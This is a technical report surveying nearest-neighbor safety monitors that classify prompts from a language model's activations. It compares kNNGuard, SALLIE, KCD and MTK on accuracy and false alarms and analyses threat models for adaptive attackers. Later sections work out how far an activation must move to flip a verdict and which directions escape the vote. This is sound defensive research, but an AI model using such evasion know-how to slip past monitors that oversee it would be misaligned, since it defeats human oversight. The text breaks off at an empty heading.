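# Adaptive attacks against nearest-neighbor safety monitors in activation space

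## What is a nearest-neighbor safety monitor, and what counts as defeating it?

A nearest-neighbor safety monitor filters the prompts that people send to a language model. Its builder collects prompts, labels each one safe or unsafe, and stores the numbers that a language model computes internally while processing it. When a new prompt comes in, the monitor compares these numbers, rather than the wording, to find the most similar labeled prompts. It flags the new prompt if most of those are unsafe. The builder hopes that requests for the same kind of thing will produce similar numbers even if they share few words.

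Developers want such filters because safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, does not work reliably. A second language model could check every prompt, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this can double the cost of running the service. Obtaining the model's internal numbers takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes them to answer. Google DeepMind already uses monitors based on these numbers for its Gemini models, but they are trained classifiers rather than nearest-neighbor monitors. Kramár's team also concedes that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular monitor in place.

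### Activations and the last token

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) writes x_ℓ(t) for the vector at token position t as it enters layer ℓ. Each layer adds two updates:

x_ℓ+1(t) = x_ℓ(t) + a_ℓ(t) + m_ℓ(t)

The attention update, a, brings in information from other positions in the text. The other update, m, comes from a small network that works on each position separately. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines two open models, with 32 and 42 layers, in which each activation has 2,560 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces about eight million numbers in the 32-layer model.

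Eight million numbers per prompt is too many to compare conveniently, so monitors usually keep only the last token's activation, at one layer or a few. Attention in these models lets each token take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt. *False Sense of Security* (2025) gives this as the reason for using the last token's vector to represent the whole prompt. The model also predicts the first token of its answer from that position, so anything it has computed about how to respond should be available there.

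A nearest-neighbor monitor can use the activation at the last token or the average of the activations at all positions. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) tried both in *SALLIE*, and the last token did better in three of four comparisons. On text, averaging flagged more than 80% of harmless prompts, which made it useless in practice.

The final vector can draw on the whole prompt, but it doesn't necessarily record all of it. Ronchetti found that a monitor that classified short prompts passably did little better than chance on prompts of over 1,000 tokens. This was partly because the stored examples were all short, and partly because one harmful passage in a long, mostly harmless document has only a small effect on the final vector.

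### How the vote works

The k-nearest-neighbor rule dates from 1951 and is about as simple as a classifier can be. The builder runs the labeled prompts through the model once and stores the resulting activations with their labels. This store is the exemplar bank. For a new prompt, the monitor computes the activation q, measures the distance from q to every entry in the bank, and picks out the k closest entries. The score is the unsafe share of them:

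s(q) = (unsafe exemplars among the k nearest) / k

If s(q) reaches a threshold τ, the monitor flags the prompt. With k = 5 and τ = 0.6, three unsafe neighbors are enough.

A common variant weights each neighbor's vote by the inverse of its distance, which can change the outcome. Suppose k = 3, with one unsafe exemplar at distance 0.1 and two safe ones at distance 0.4. The plain vote gives the prompt a score of 1/3, so it passes a threshold of 1/2. Weighting the votes by 10, 2.5 and 2.5 raises the score to 2/3, and the monitor flags the prompt.

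Everything depends on what "close" means. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two vectors. Cosine distance looks only at direction:

d(q, h) = 1 − (q · h) / (‖q‖ ‖h‖)

Here q · h is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖q‖ is the length of q. Take q = (3, 4) and a bank of two exemplars, (6, 8) and (4, 3). The Euclidean distances are 5 and about 1.4, so (4, 3) is nearer. The cosine distances are 0 and 0.04, so (6, 8) is nearer by that measure. It points in the same direction as q. If one exemplar is safe and the other unsafe, the monitor's verdict depends on which measure it uses. When the builder first scales all vectors to length one, both measures pick the same neighbors, because squared Euclidean distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance. Stretching an activation can help an attacker against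 Euclidean distance but has no effect on plain cosine distance, where the attacker has to change the activation's direction.

A trained probe, the kind of monitor that Kramár's team built, classifies the same activations using weights learned from labeled examples. It doesn't use the examples after training. In the simplest probe, the weights define a single flat boundary through the space of activations. A nearest-neighbor monitor learns no weights, and its boundary lies where the predominant label among nearby exemplars changes, so it can bend around any one of them.

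### Measuring errors

Each threshold gives the monitor a detection rate, which is the share of attack prompts it flags, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, operators can usually tolerate only a very low false alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would have ten thousand false alarms a day.

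Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. In Ronchetti's results, the AUROC of the activation scores on harmful-content prompts, averaged over the two models, fell from 0.742 on short prompts to 0.554 on long ones.

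A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested trained monitors, including one that combined activations with the visible text and reached an AUROC of 0.957. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught 64% of the cases it was meant to catch. On a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out an injected instruction. Gao counted alarms on these tasks per task, over ten attempts at each. This is a strict way to count, but alarms do accumulate this way when a monitor checks the same job repeatedly. A 5% false alarm rate per check becomes about 40% over ten independent checks.

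All these figures also depend on which attack prompts the tester used. A 95% detection rate applies only to that set of prompts, and an attacker can search for ones the monitor misses instead of sampling from the set at random.

### Why builders like the method

The main attraction of a nearest-neighbor monitor is that it is quick to set up and update. The monitor in Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan's *kNNGuard* (2026) uses a bank of 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts, and moving it to a new subject requires only a new bank. According to Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), an account by the security company that helped develop the monitor, building that bank took 7.95 seconds. A bank of 13,854 prompts took about seven minutes, compared with about seven hours to fine-tune the same model as a classifier. An operator can add a few examples of a new kind of attack and have an updated monitor within a minute.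 A "training-free" monitor still needs tuning, because someone has to choose k, the layers and the threshold.

The verdicts are also easy to trace. To find out why the monitor flagged a prompt, a person can read the neighbors whose labels decided the vote. If one has the wrong label, deleting it fixes the problem at the source. But reading the neighbors doesn't explain why the model placed the new prompt near them.

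The monitor's one firm requirement is access to the model's internals. Azov and colleagues note that their monitor applies directly only to open-weight models that the operator hosts. For a model that customers can reach only through a provider's interface, they suggest placing a separate open model in front to supply the activations, though they did not test this.

### Four levels of attacker

A bank of 100 prompts is small, and builders tend to fill banks from public collections. This makes the monitor convenient to build but may also help an attacker, to a degree that depends on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), a study of detectors for manipulated images, distinguishes attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge of the detector. For nearest-neighbor monitors, it helps to split limited knowledge into two cases.

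| Attacker | What the attacker has | A typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the monitor | The model, and attacks made without regard to any monitor | Someone reusing a published jailbreak (a prompt built to get around refusal training) |
| Sees only verdicts | The ability to submit prompts and observe which ones get through | A customer of a hosted service |
| Knows or can guess the bank | The stored prompts or a similar collection, but not every setting | An outsider who recognizes the public dataset behind the bank |
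| White-box | The model, the monitor, the bank and the threshold | An insider, or anyone at all if the operator uses published parts with default settings |

Only the attacker in the top row makes static attacks, and most published detection rates describe that attacker. The others adapt.

An attacker who sees only verdicts learns just whether each attempt was flagged, and may have trouble telling the monitor's block from the model's own refusal. But the attacker can combine what they learn from many attempts, so the operator's best protection at this level of access may be to limit the number of attempts per account.

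*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detection methods, classifies attackers separately by what they know about the monitor and what they know about the model. The distinction matters here because a list of the stored prompts is most useful to someone who can compute their activations, which requires the model's weights. If the weights are public, an attacker who guesses the stored prompts can build a working copy of the monitor and practice against it without sending the operator any suspicious prompts. Otherwise, the attacker has to practice on another model and hope that the results carry over.

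Testing against a white-box attacker is useful, even if such an attacker may seem unrealistically strong, because secrets leak and a monitor that withstands someone who knows everything about it should withstand people who know less. This reasoning holds only if the white-box attack is competent, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. The plain vote changes in jumps of 1/k and is flat in between, so the attacker can't use gradient descent to lower the score without first finding a smooth substitute for the vote.

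### Two conditions at once

An attack succeeds if a single prompt x makes the model produce a harmful output and also keeps the monitor's score s(h(x)) below the threshold, where h(x) is the activation that x produces. Carlini and Wagner held their best-informed attacker to the equivalent standard for images, which was to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time.

An attack defeats the monitor only if the prompt passes as safe and the model's answer is harmful. A request for a soup recipe will land among the safe exemplars, but it does no harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) likewise requires that a prompt that passes any filter also elicit something harmful. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) notes that flagging a request the model would have refused anyway adds no protection, so the misses that matter are on requests the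 model answers.

The two conditions arguably conflict. The model computes its answer from its activations, so if a harmful prompt's activation sits among those of harmless prompts, the model will presumably treat the prompt as harmless and give a harmless reply. On this view, an attacker who disguises a request well enough to move the activation also removes the information the model needs to answer it.

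The argument has three gaps. First, as the model writes its answer, it can draw on every earlier position through attention, not just the last token's activation, and those positions may hold the details of the request. Second, distance sums over thousands of numbers, and perhaps only a small part of that total bears on whether the answer does harm. Third, the monitor may not measure the activations that produce the answer. A separate model placed in front has its own activations, and even with a single model, kNNGuard normally puts a classification instruction before the prompt, which changes the activations. There is less reason to expect a conflict when what the monitor measures is only loosely linked to what produces the answer.

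Some evidence suggests that the conditions can go together. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* tested 647 harmful requests, each in three wordings that stated the same intent more or less plainly. The softer the wording, the less harmful the request appeared in the model's internal representation, and those were the requests the model answered. Every monitor in the study, whether it used text or activations, was weakest on exactly the prompts that the model answered, even though no one had optimized them against a monitor. If the same internal representation of harm drives both the model's refusal and the monitor's flag, one change of wording can prevent both.

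An attack could still leave the model's answers harmful in intent but too garbled to use. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found this loss of quality across many attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the loss shrinks as models become more capable, though it tends to persist on tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

We can measure how much producing harmful output conflicts with evading the monitor. Suppose 40% of an attacker's prompts produce harmful output and 40% go unflagged. If the two were independent, 16% would do both. With the same separate rates, the actual share that does both, called the joint evasion rate, could be anywhere from zero, where the monitor flags every prompt that produces harmful output, to 40%, where it flags none of them.

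## How do current monitors reach a verdict, and how well do they catch ordinary attacks?

Four monitors published in 2026 cover the main ways of turning nearby exemplars into a verdict. kNNGuard and SALLIE count votes. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents KCD (K-nearest Contrastive Detection), which compares distances. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics), which compares ranks. All four use the last token's activation and need both safe and unsafe exemplars.

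| Monitor | Exemplar bank | Layers used | Neighbors used | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 50 safe, 50 unsafe | Nine, evenly spaced | 13 | Votes weighted by closeness, combined with a second score from the text |
| SALLIE | About 45,000 safe, 20,000 unsafe | An unbroken range, chosen by tuning | 3 to 11 | Plain share of unsafe votes |
| KCD | About 2,000 in all | One, usually past the early layers | The 50th nearest of each label | Difference between two distances |
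| MTK | 800 safe, 800 unsafe | All | The 10 nearest safe ones | Ranks, layer by layer |

### Counting votes

The classification instruction that kNNGuard puts before each prompt probably helps separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, because the model is about to give its own classification when it produces the last token's activation. But the operator can't reuse the activations from the run that answers the user, because that run doesn't contain the instruction. Abdelfattah and colleagues describe the instruction as optional.

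Ronchetti sets out the rest of the calculation. At each of the nine layers, the monitor standardizes the activation h. For each number in it, the monitor subtracts the bank's mean μ and divides by the bank's standard deviation σ:

h̃ = (h − μ) / σ

Without this step, a few numbers that are large for every prompt could dominate the cosine distance. The monitor then finds the 13 exemplars at the smallest cosine distances d_i and takes a weighted vote, where y_i is 1 for an unsafe exemplar and 0 for a safe one:

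s_ℓ = Σ (y_i / d_i) / Σ (1 / d_i)

Suppose there are only three neighbors, an unsafe exemplar at distance 0.2 and safe ones at 0.4 and 0.5. Weighting each by the inverse of its distance gives weights of 5, 2.5 and 2, so the unsafe score is 5 / 9.5, or 0.53. A plain count gives 1/3, so only the weighted vote reaches a threshold of 0.5.

The two rules also respond differently to small changes in the activation. If the prompt's activation shifts so that the unsafe exemplar is at distance 0.23 instead of 0.2, and the other distances stay the same, the weighted score drops to 0.49 and the prompt passes. The plain share stays at 1/3 until a different exemplar enters the top three. An attacker who can compute the weighted score can therefore use it to tell whether each small change helps, at least while the neighbors stay the same.

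The weights may matter less with kNNGuard's actual settings than in this example. Ronchetti found that even short prompts had an average cosine distance of about 0.7 from their 13 neighbors, where 1 means two vectors are at right angles. An exemplar at 0.6 gets only a third more weight than one at 0.8. The neighbors also make up 13% of the whole bank, so the vote reflects a broad region rather than a few close matches.

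Each layer now has a score, and the monitor gives more weight to layers where the bank's two classes are further apart. It measures this with the Fisher ratio:

J_ℓ = (squared distance between the two class means) / (spread of the safe class + spread of the unsafe class)

The spread of a class is the average squared distance of its exemplars from their mean. The weight of a layer is exp(J_ℓ) divided by the sum of exp(J) over all nine layers. The activation score s_act is the weighted average of the nine layer scores. A layer with a ratio J_ℓ of 1 gets about 1.6 times the weight of a layer with a ratio of 0.5, so all nine layers noticeably affect s_act unless one separates the classes far better than the rest.

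kNNGuard also computes a second score, s_emb, from a sentence embedding. This is a vector of 384 numbers that a small separate model produces to represent the meaning of a text. The monitor runs the same weighted vote on embeddings of the stored prompts. It then measures how far each of the two scores is from 0.5, which it treats as that score's confidence. If one confidence exceeds the other by more than 0.1, the more confident score becomes the final score. Otherwise, the monitor averages the two scores, weighted by confidence.

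This rule can discard a correct detection. Suppose an unsafe prompt has an activation score of 0.8 and an embedding score of 0.05. The confidences are 0.3 and 0.45, the gap is 0.15, and the final score is 0.05. The prompt passes because the embedding score has the higher confidence, even though the activations clearly indicated that the prompt was unsafe.

SALLIE, from Azov and colleagues, is simpler. It works on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and its bank mixes the two. At each layer, it can first compress the activations with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the stored activations vary most. It then finds the k nearest exemplars by cosine similarity and takes the plain share that are unsafe. The final score is the average of these shares over a range of layers L:

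p̄ = (1 / |L|) Σ p_ℓ

On Phi-3.5, a small open model from Microsoft, the tuned settings for text were five neighbors at each of the first 16 layers and a threshold of 0.65. This gives 80 votes, and the monitor flags a prompt when at least 52 are unsafe. The same exemplar can be a neighbor at several layers, so the votes may come from far fewer than 80 exemplars.

The tuned threshold varies widely across settings. For images on the same model it was 0.06, so a small minority of unsafe votes is enough for an unsafe verdict. For images on Gemma-3 it was 0.95. An operator who reads the score as a probability of harm will be badly misled, and one who moves the monitor to another model has to retune the threshold.

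### Comparing distances

A vote depends on the labels of the closest exemplars, while KCD measures how far a prompt is from each class separately. To choose a layer, Hua and colleagues use pairs of prompts with almost the same wording, one harmless and one harmful, so that differences of topic and style largely cancel out. They look for the layers that best separate the two classes, judging by the width of the gap between them, the tightness of the clusters, and the distance between class means relative to spread.

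The next step requires training. A small neural network compresses each activation, typically several thousand numbers, to 256. Its training has two objectives. One pulls prompts from the same dataset together and pushes different datasets apart. The other pushes the average safe prompt away from the average unsafe one until they are at least a margin m apart:

L_sep = max(0, m − ‖μ_safe − μ_unsafe‖)

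The second objective gets about five times the weight of the first. Hua's team found that the compressed vectors worked better than raw activations or activations reduced by principal component analysis. But a network trained to recognize which dataset a prompt came from may learn the quirks of the datasets rather than anything about harm.

KCD scales the compressed vector to length one and computes the score:

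s = (distance to the k-th nearest safe exemplar) − (distance to the k-th nearest unsafe exemplar)

A positive score means that the unsafe exemplars are closer. In the three-neighbor example, the nearest safe exemplar is at 0.4 and the nearest unsafe one is at 0.2, so with k = 1 the score is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Adding a second unsafe exemplar at 0.9 and setting k = 2 changes the score to 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, where 0.5 is the distance to the second-nearest safe exemplar. This score suggests a safe prompt. The close unsafe exemplar no longer counts because no other unsafe exemplars are near it. Hua's team set k to 50 for this reason, so that a few mislabeled or odd exemplars can hardly change the result.

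The score has a rationale in probability. If the k-th nearest of N exemplars lies at distance r, the density of exemplars around the prompt is roughly k / (N V r^D), where D is the number of dimensions and V is a constant. Dividing the unsafe density by the safe one gives

(N_safe / N_unsafe) × (r_safe / r_unsafe)^D

If both classes have the same number of exemplars, this ratio exceeds 1 exactly when r_safe is greater than r_unsafe, which is also when KCD's score is positive. Comparing the two distances is therefore a rough way to estimate which class is more likely to produce an activation like this one.

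When k is large, adding a few examples of a new kind of attack to the bank barely changes the distance to the kth neighbor. KCD uses the 50th neighbor, and Hua and colleagues tested it on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, each of which looked fairly innocent. It failed to detect them when its training data held no examples, but improved dramatically with five to ten. Most of that gain presumably came from retraining the compression network. If so, an operator can't keep KCD up to date simply by adding a few prompts to the bank.

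These monitors store both harmless inputs and attacks because unfamiliar harmless inputs, like attacks, are far from the familiar harmless ones, and only distance to known attacks can tell them apart. Hua's team tested JailDAM, an earlier detector that learns only what harmless inputs look like and flags whatever differs. When they added harmless inputs of unfamiliar kinds, such as questions about medical images, its precision (the share of flagged inputs that were attacks) fell from 95% to 57%.

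*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) takes the opposite approach and stores only harmful requests, on the grounds that they form a tight cluster while harmless ones vary widely. Its detector flags a prompt if the average distance to the K nearest stored requests is small enough. Instead of activations, the detector uses the probabilities that the model assigns to selected candidates for the first token of its answer, so it needs access to those probabilities but not to the model's internals.

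### Comparing ranks

At each layer, MTK sorts all 1,600 exemplars by their distance from the prompt. The layer's score is the average position of the ten nearest safe exemplars in that order. Distances affect the score only through the order, so doubling all of them would not change it. If the ten nearest exemplars are all safe, they hold positions 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5, the lowest possible value. If 100 unsafe exemplars come first, the ten nearest safe ones hold positions 101 to 110 and the average is 105.5. In the three-neighbor example, the two safe exemplars are in positions 2 and 3, with an average of 2.5.

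For a model with 32 layers, MTK passes a sequence of 32 averages to an isolation forest, a standard tool for finding outliers. The forest repeatedly picks a layer at random and splits the data at a random value, so an unusual sequence ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. Zhang and colleagues train the forest only on sequences from safe prompts, although the ranks depend on the unsafe exemplars. They set the threshold so that a chosen share of safe prompts, such as 5%, exceeds it.

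Keeping the sequence preserves information that an average loses. If SALLIE averaged over all layers, a prompt with only unsafe neighbors in the first half of the layers and only safe ones in the second half would score 0.5, the same as a prompt with evenly mixed neighbors throughout. Zhang's team believes that this change from unsafe to safe neighbors is typical of jailbreaks. A jailbreak contains a harmful request, so early layers place it near other harmful requests. It also contains something that makes the model comply, and in later layers it moves toward prompts that the model answers.

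*Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) had described much the same movement. In a small test with 60 harmless prompts, 60 harmful prompts and jailbreaks from four methods, the jailbreaks were closer to the harmful prompts at early layers and moved toward the center of the harmless ones at deeper layers. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that jailbreaks could move between the two sides more than once.

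If jailbreaks do move like this, the choice of layers matters a lot, but the best layers differ across studies. SALLIE's tuning selected the first half of the network for text on both Phi-3.5 and Gemma-3. KCD did best on layers 14 to 16 of one model and 20 to 22 of another. MTK worked better with the deeper half than the shallower half, and best with all layers. The studies used different models, attacks and scoring rules, so there may be no single best depth. A builder has to test the choice on the model in question.

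### Averages instead of exemplars

A related family of monitors replaces the bank with a summary of each class. The simplest version stores the average activation of the safe prompts and that of the unsafe prompts, and asks which average, or prototype, is closer to the new prompt. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the comparison works out as

‖q − μ_safe‖² − ‖q − μ_unsafe‖² = 2q · (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) + constant

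The right-hand side is linear in q, so the boundary between safe and unsafe is flat, as in the simplest trained probe. Many prototype methods use the Mahalanobis distance instead, which divides out the spread of the class in each direction:

D(q, μ) = √((q − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (q − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together. A deviation of a given size counts for more in a direction where the class varies little. If each class has its own Σ, the boundary can curve.

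The Latent Prototype Moderator uses this distance and needs no training beyond computing the summaries. It grew out of *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* by Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025), who had first trained a small classifier on the last token's activation. That classifier caught 87% of the unsafe prompts in a jailbreak dataset and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary exam questions. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* extends the method to several layers with negligible overhead.

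Prototypes take little storage and average out labeling errors, but they are harder to correct. Adding five examples to a class of 100 moves its average less than 5% of the way toward the new examples. In a nearest-neighbor monitor with a small k, the same five examples can decide every vote in their neighborhood. Operators also can't trace a prototype monitor's alarm to the stored prompts that led to it.

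Storing individual examples does not seem to make a monitor more accurate on static attacks, at least in the one close comparison. Hua and colleagues built a variant of KCD that uses the same compressed activations but summarizes each dataset by its mean and covariance. Its AUROC was 97.1% to 98.6% across models and layers, against 96.1% to 97.7% for KCD. At the thresholds they chose, KCD had fewer false alarms.

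However, a monitor can fail if it summarizes each class too crudely. Azov's team tested a method that reduces each class to one average at each layer. On text, it caught only 18% of jailbreaks and flagged 77% of harmless prompts.

### Results on static attacks

Most of the studies report the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed. A perfect detector scores 1. Harmless prompts that pass correctly don't appear in the formula, so the result depends heavily on how many harmless prompts the tester included.

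Abdelfattah and colleagues report that kNNGuard achieved a mean F1 of 87.4% over six domains and took 47 milliseconds per prompt. They compare it with two language models that Nvidia fine-tuned as guardrails. Llama Nemotron Topic Guard scored 82.7% and took 126 milliseconds, and Llama Nemotron Safety Guard scored 79.2% and took 455 milliseconds. kNNGuard's advantage in F1 is less clear than its advantage in speed, because the researchers tested each guardrail only on the domains it was meant for, and they caution that the averages are not fully comparable.

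The domains also differ greatly in difficulty. Three test whether a prompt or output belongs to a coding or medical application, and kNNGuard scored between 95.3% and 99.3% on them. If 87.4% is a plain average of the six, the other three (unsafe content, jailbreaks and prompt injection, where an attacker uses text to try to override the application's instructions) average about 77%, slightly below the Safety Guard's 79.2% on safety domains. kNNGuard is evidently very good at keeping a coding assistant on topic. As a safety monitor, it looks roughly comparable to a fine-tuned guardrail and takes much less compute to run.

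Ronchetti's replication supports the more modest interpretation. On short prompts from a public collection of harmful and harmless content, the full monitor had an AUROC of 0.81 with one small model and 0.75 with another.

Only Azov and colleagues directly compared two of the four designs, SALLIE and KCD. They ran both on the same three models with the same data, and set every threshold to miss as few attacks as possible while flagging at most 0.1% of harmless prompts in a validation set. The final test had 1,559 attacks and 1,060 harmless inputs, none of them used for tuning. They also asked GPT-4.1-Mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, to classify each input directly. The KCD figures are averages over three training runs.

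| Monitor and model | Text attacks caught | Harmless text flagged | Image attacks caught | Harmless images flagged | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE, Phi-3.5 | 66% | 0.5% | 100% | 11% | 0.87 |
| KCD, Phi-3.5 | 94% | 32% | 99% | 9% | 0.91 |
| SALLIE, Gemma-3 | 77% | 6% | 71% | 0% | 0.84 |
| KCD, Gemma-3 | 69% | 4% | 90% | 34% | 0.81 |
| SALLIE, SmolVLM2 | 40% | 0.2% | 28% | 0% | 0.52 |
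| KCD, SmolVLM2 | 9% | 7% | 17% | 1% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 97% | 0% | 74% | 0.2% | 0.93 |

On Phi-3.5, KCD has the higher F1, but it flags about a third of harmless text prompts, too many for an operator to use it on text. SALLIE's overall F1 of 0.87 obscures a gap between images and text, since it caught every image attack but missed a third of the text attacks. Its F1 on text alone was 0.79, only slightly above the 0.75 of PIShield, a trained classifier in the same test that flagged every harmless text prompt. PIShield could still score 0.75 because attacks outnumbered harmless prompts by three to two.

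In real traffic, by contrast, harmless inputs outnumber attacks. If SALLIE on Phi-3.5 faced the same attacks with 100 times as many harmless inputs, and its error rates stayed the same, it would raise 1,246 correct alarms and about 5,200 false ones. Its F1 would fall from 0.87 to 0.31. Detection and false alarm rates don't depend on the ratio of attacks to harmless inputs, so they are more useful than F1 for choosing a monitor.

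The table also shows that thresholds can carry over poorly to new data. Every monitor's threshold was meant to allow at most 0.1% false alarms, yet SALLIE on Gemma-3 flagged 6% of harmless text and KCD on Phi-3.5 flagged 32%. More tuning didn't always help. When Azov's team kept the general settings for images on Phi-3.5 and adjusted only the threshold, SALLIE's F1 rose to 0.99 with no false alarms, better than with full tuning.

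KCD may deserve more credit than this comparison gives it, because Azov's team built the competing monitor and ran KCD with k = 40 on a much larger training set than its designers used. But they also tried KCD's own rule for setting the threshold, and the false alarm rate on images then exceeded 85% on all three models. A more basic problem is that KCD's compression network varies between training runs. For text on Gemma-3, three runs that differed only in their random starting point had F1 scores of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32. Hua and colleagues also noticed high variance, which they attributed to fitting about a million parameters to 2,000 examples.

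KCD looks considerably stronger in Hua's own tests. Hua's team trained it on two families of attack from one collection and tested it on a third, which is a fairer test of new attacks than most. Over 20 runs, the mean AUROC was between 96% and 98%, and KCD caught 94% to 97% of attacks. But the false alarm rate was between 10% and 22.5%, because the threshold balanced missed attacks against false alarms on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs. The team suggests that operators could choose a stricter threshold, and says that a high AUROC should keep detection high. Azov's results give reason to doubt that detection would reliably stay high.

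KCD is faster than SALLIE, adding only about 4% to the time the model takes to process a prompt. SALLIE took 712 milliseconds for a 1,000-token text on Phi-3.5, including 420 milliseconds spent searching its far larger bank. GPT-4.1-Mini had the best overall F1 in the table, so on text the reason to use a nearest-neighbor monitor is to avoid calling another model rather than to improve accuracy. On images, the best SALLIE and KCD configurations caught many attacks that GPT-4.1-Mini missed.

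Zhang and colleagues tested MTK against ten published jailbreak methods on four open models from 2023 and 2024. Its mean AUROC was 0.94, and it ranked first among eight detectors in 31 of the 40 attack-model combinations. MTK was also unusually consistent, with a lowest AUROC of 0.835, while several competitors fell below 0.5, worse than guessing, on some attacks. In a separate, harder test, the team optimized prompts against MTK itself.

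Harmless prompts that sound dangerous are a common source of false alarms. In one example from the study, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. With the threshold set at 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts, MTK flagged only 2% of these harder prompts and caught 95% of jailbreaks made with one well-known method. The false alarm rate was lower on the harder prompts surely in part because a quarter of MTK's safe exemplars came from the same collection as the test prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the team also added such prompts to the other detectors' training data, and although their false alarms mostly fell, most of them also caught a smaller share of jailbreaks.

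The unsafe exemplars have a similar overlap with the test prompts. Zhang's team says the bank and the test prompts came from different datasets, but about a third of the unsafe exemplars came from AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that the team also used to generate the test jailbreaks. This probably didn't inflate the results much. When the team filled the unsafe half of the bank from a single source, AdvBench gave an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89, and another collection gave 0.82 to 0.93, depending on the safe exemplars.

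MTK's performance when false alarms must be rare matters more to an operator. Against the same well-known jailbreak method, it caught 93% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate and 74% at 1%. At 0.1%, it caught 19%, while the two other detectors in that comparison caught 12% and 3%.

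## How far must an activation move before the verdict changes?

To get past a nearest-neighbor monitor, an attacker has to move a prompt's activation from a region the monitor flags to one it passes. The bank and the scoring rule determine these regions, so anyone who has both can calculate the shortest such move, or at least bound it. It is less clear what this distance implies about the difficulty of a real attack, because attackers can change the activation only by changing the prompt's wording.

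### One neighbor

The simplest monitor gives each prompt the label of its single nearest exemplar. The points that are closer to an exemplar h than to any other form its Voronoi cell:

Vor(h) = {x : d(x, h) ≤ d(x, h′) for every other exemplar h′}

With Euclidean distance, the points equally far from two exemplars form a flat boundary midway between them, called the bisector. An exemplar's cell is the region on its side of every bisector between it and another exemplar. Cells are therefore convex, as *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes, and the monitor's boundary consists of the faces where safe and unsafe cells meet.

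Suppose the bank has an unsafe exemplar at (0, 0) and a safe one at (4, 0), and a new prompt's activation is at (1, 2). The bisector is the vertical line x = 2. The shortest path to it is one unit to the right, to (2, 2), and any step beyond that changes the verdict to safe. Moving straight toward the safe exemplar takes 1.20 units to reach the same line.

With a second unsafe exemplar at (2, 4), moving to (2, 2) no longer works, because that point is 2 units from the new exemplar and 2.83 from the safe one. The attacker now has to reach the safe side of two bisectors. The nearest point is where they meet, at (2, 1.5), so the shortest move is now 1.12 units.

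Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, showed how to find this move for any bank. For each safe exemplar h_j, they look for the shortest move δ that brings the activation q at least as close to h_j as to every unsafe exemplar h_i:

minimize ½‖δ‖² subject to ‖q + δ − h_j‖² ≤ ‖q + δ − h_i‖² for every unsafe h_i

The term ‖q + δ‖² appears on both sides of each constraint and cancels, leaving one linear constraint on δ per unsafe exemplar. Minimizing the squared length of δ under these constraints is a quadratic program, which can be solved efficiently with standard methods. The attacker solves one program for each safe exemplar and keeps the shortest δ. This avoids constructing all the cells, which would take time exponential in the number of dimensions.

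Wang's team tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each test image had about 54,000 programs, but quick checks ruled out all but two or three on average. Processing 100 images took about three minutes. Moves straight toward a nearby image of another digit were 24% longer on average than the shortest moves. Against a one-neighbor monitor with 50 safe and 50 unsafe exemplars, a white-box attacker would have only 50 small programs to solve and could find the exact distance almost instantly.

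A small bank also leaves most directions out of the vote. Split the activation into a part q∥, which lies in the flat subspace that contains the exemplars, and a part q⊥ at right angles to it. By Pythagoras,

‖q − h_i‖² = ‖q∥ − h_i‖² + ‖q⊥‖²

The last term is the same for every exemplar, so it can't change their order. A hundred exemplars span at most 99 dimensions, while the activations in the models Ronchetti examined have 2,560. At each layer, an activation can therefore move in at least 2,461 independent directions without changing which exemplars are nearest, and much the same is true with cosine distance. If the model represents details of a harmful request in those directions, they will not affect a plain vote.

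### Several neighbors

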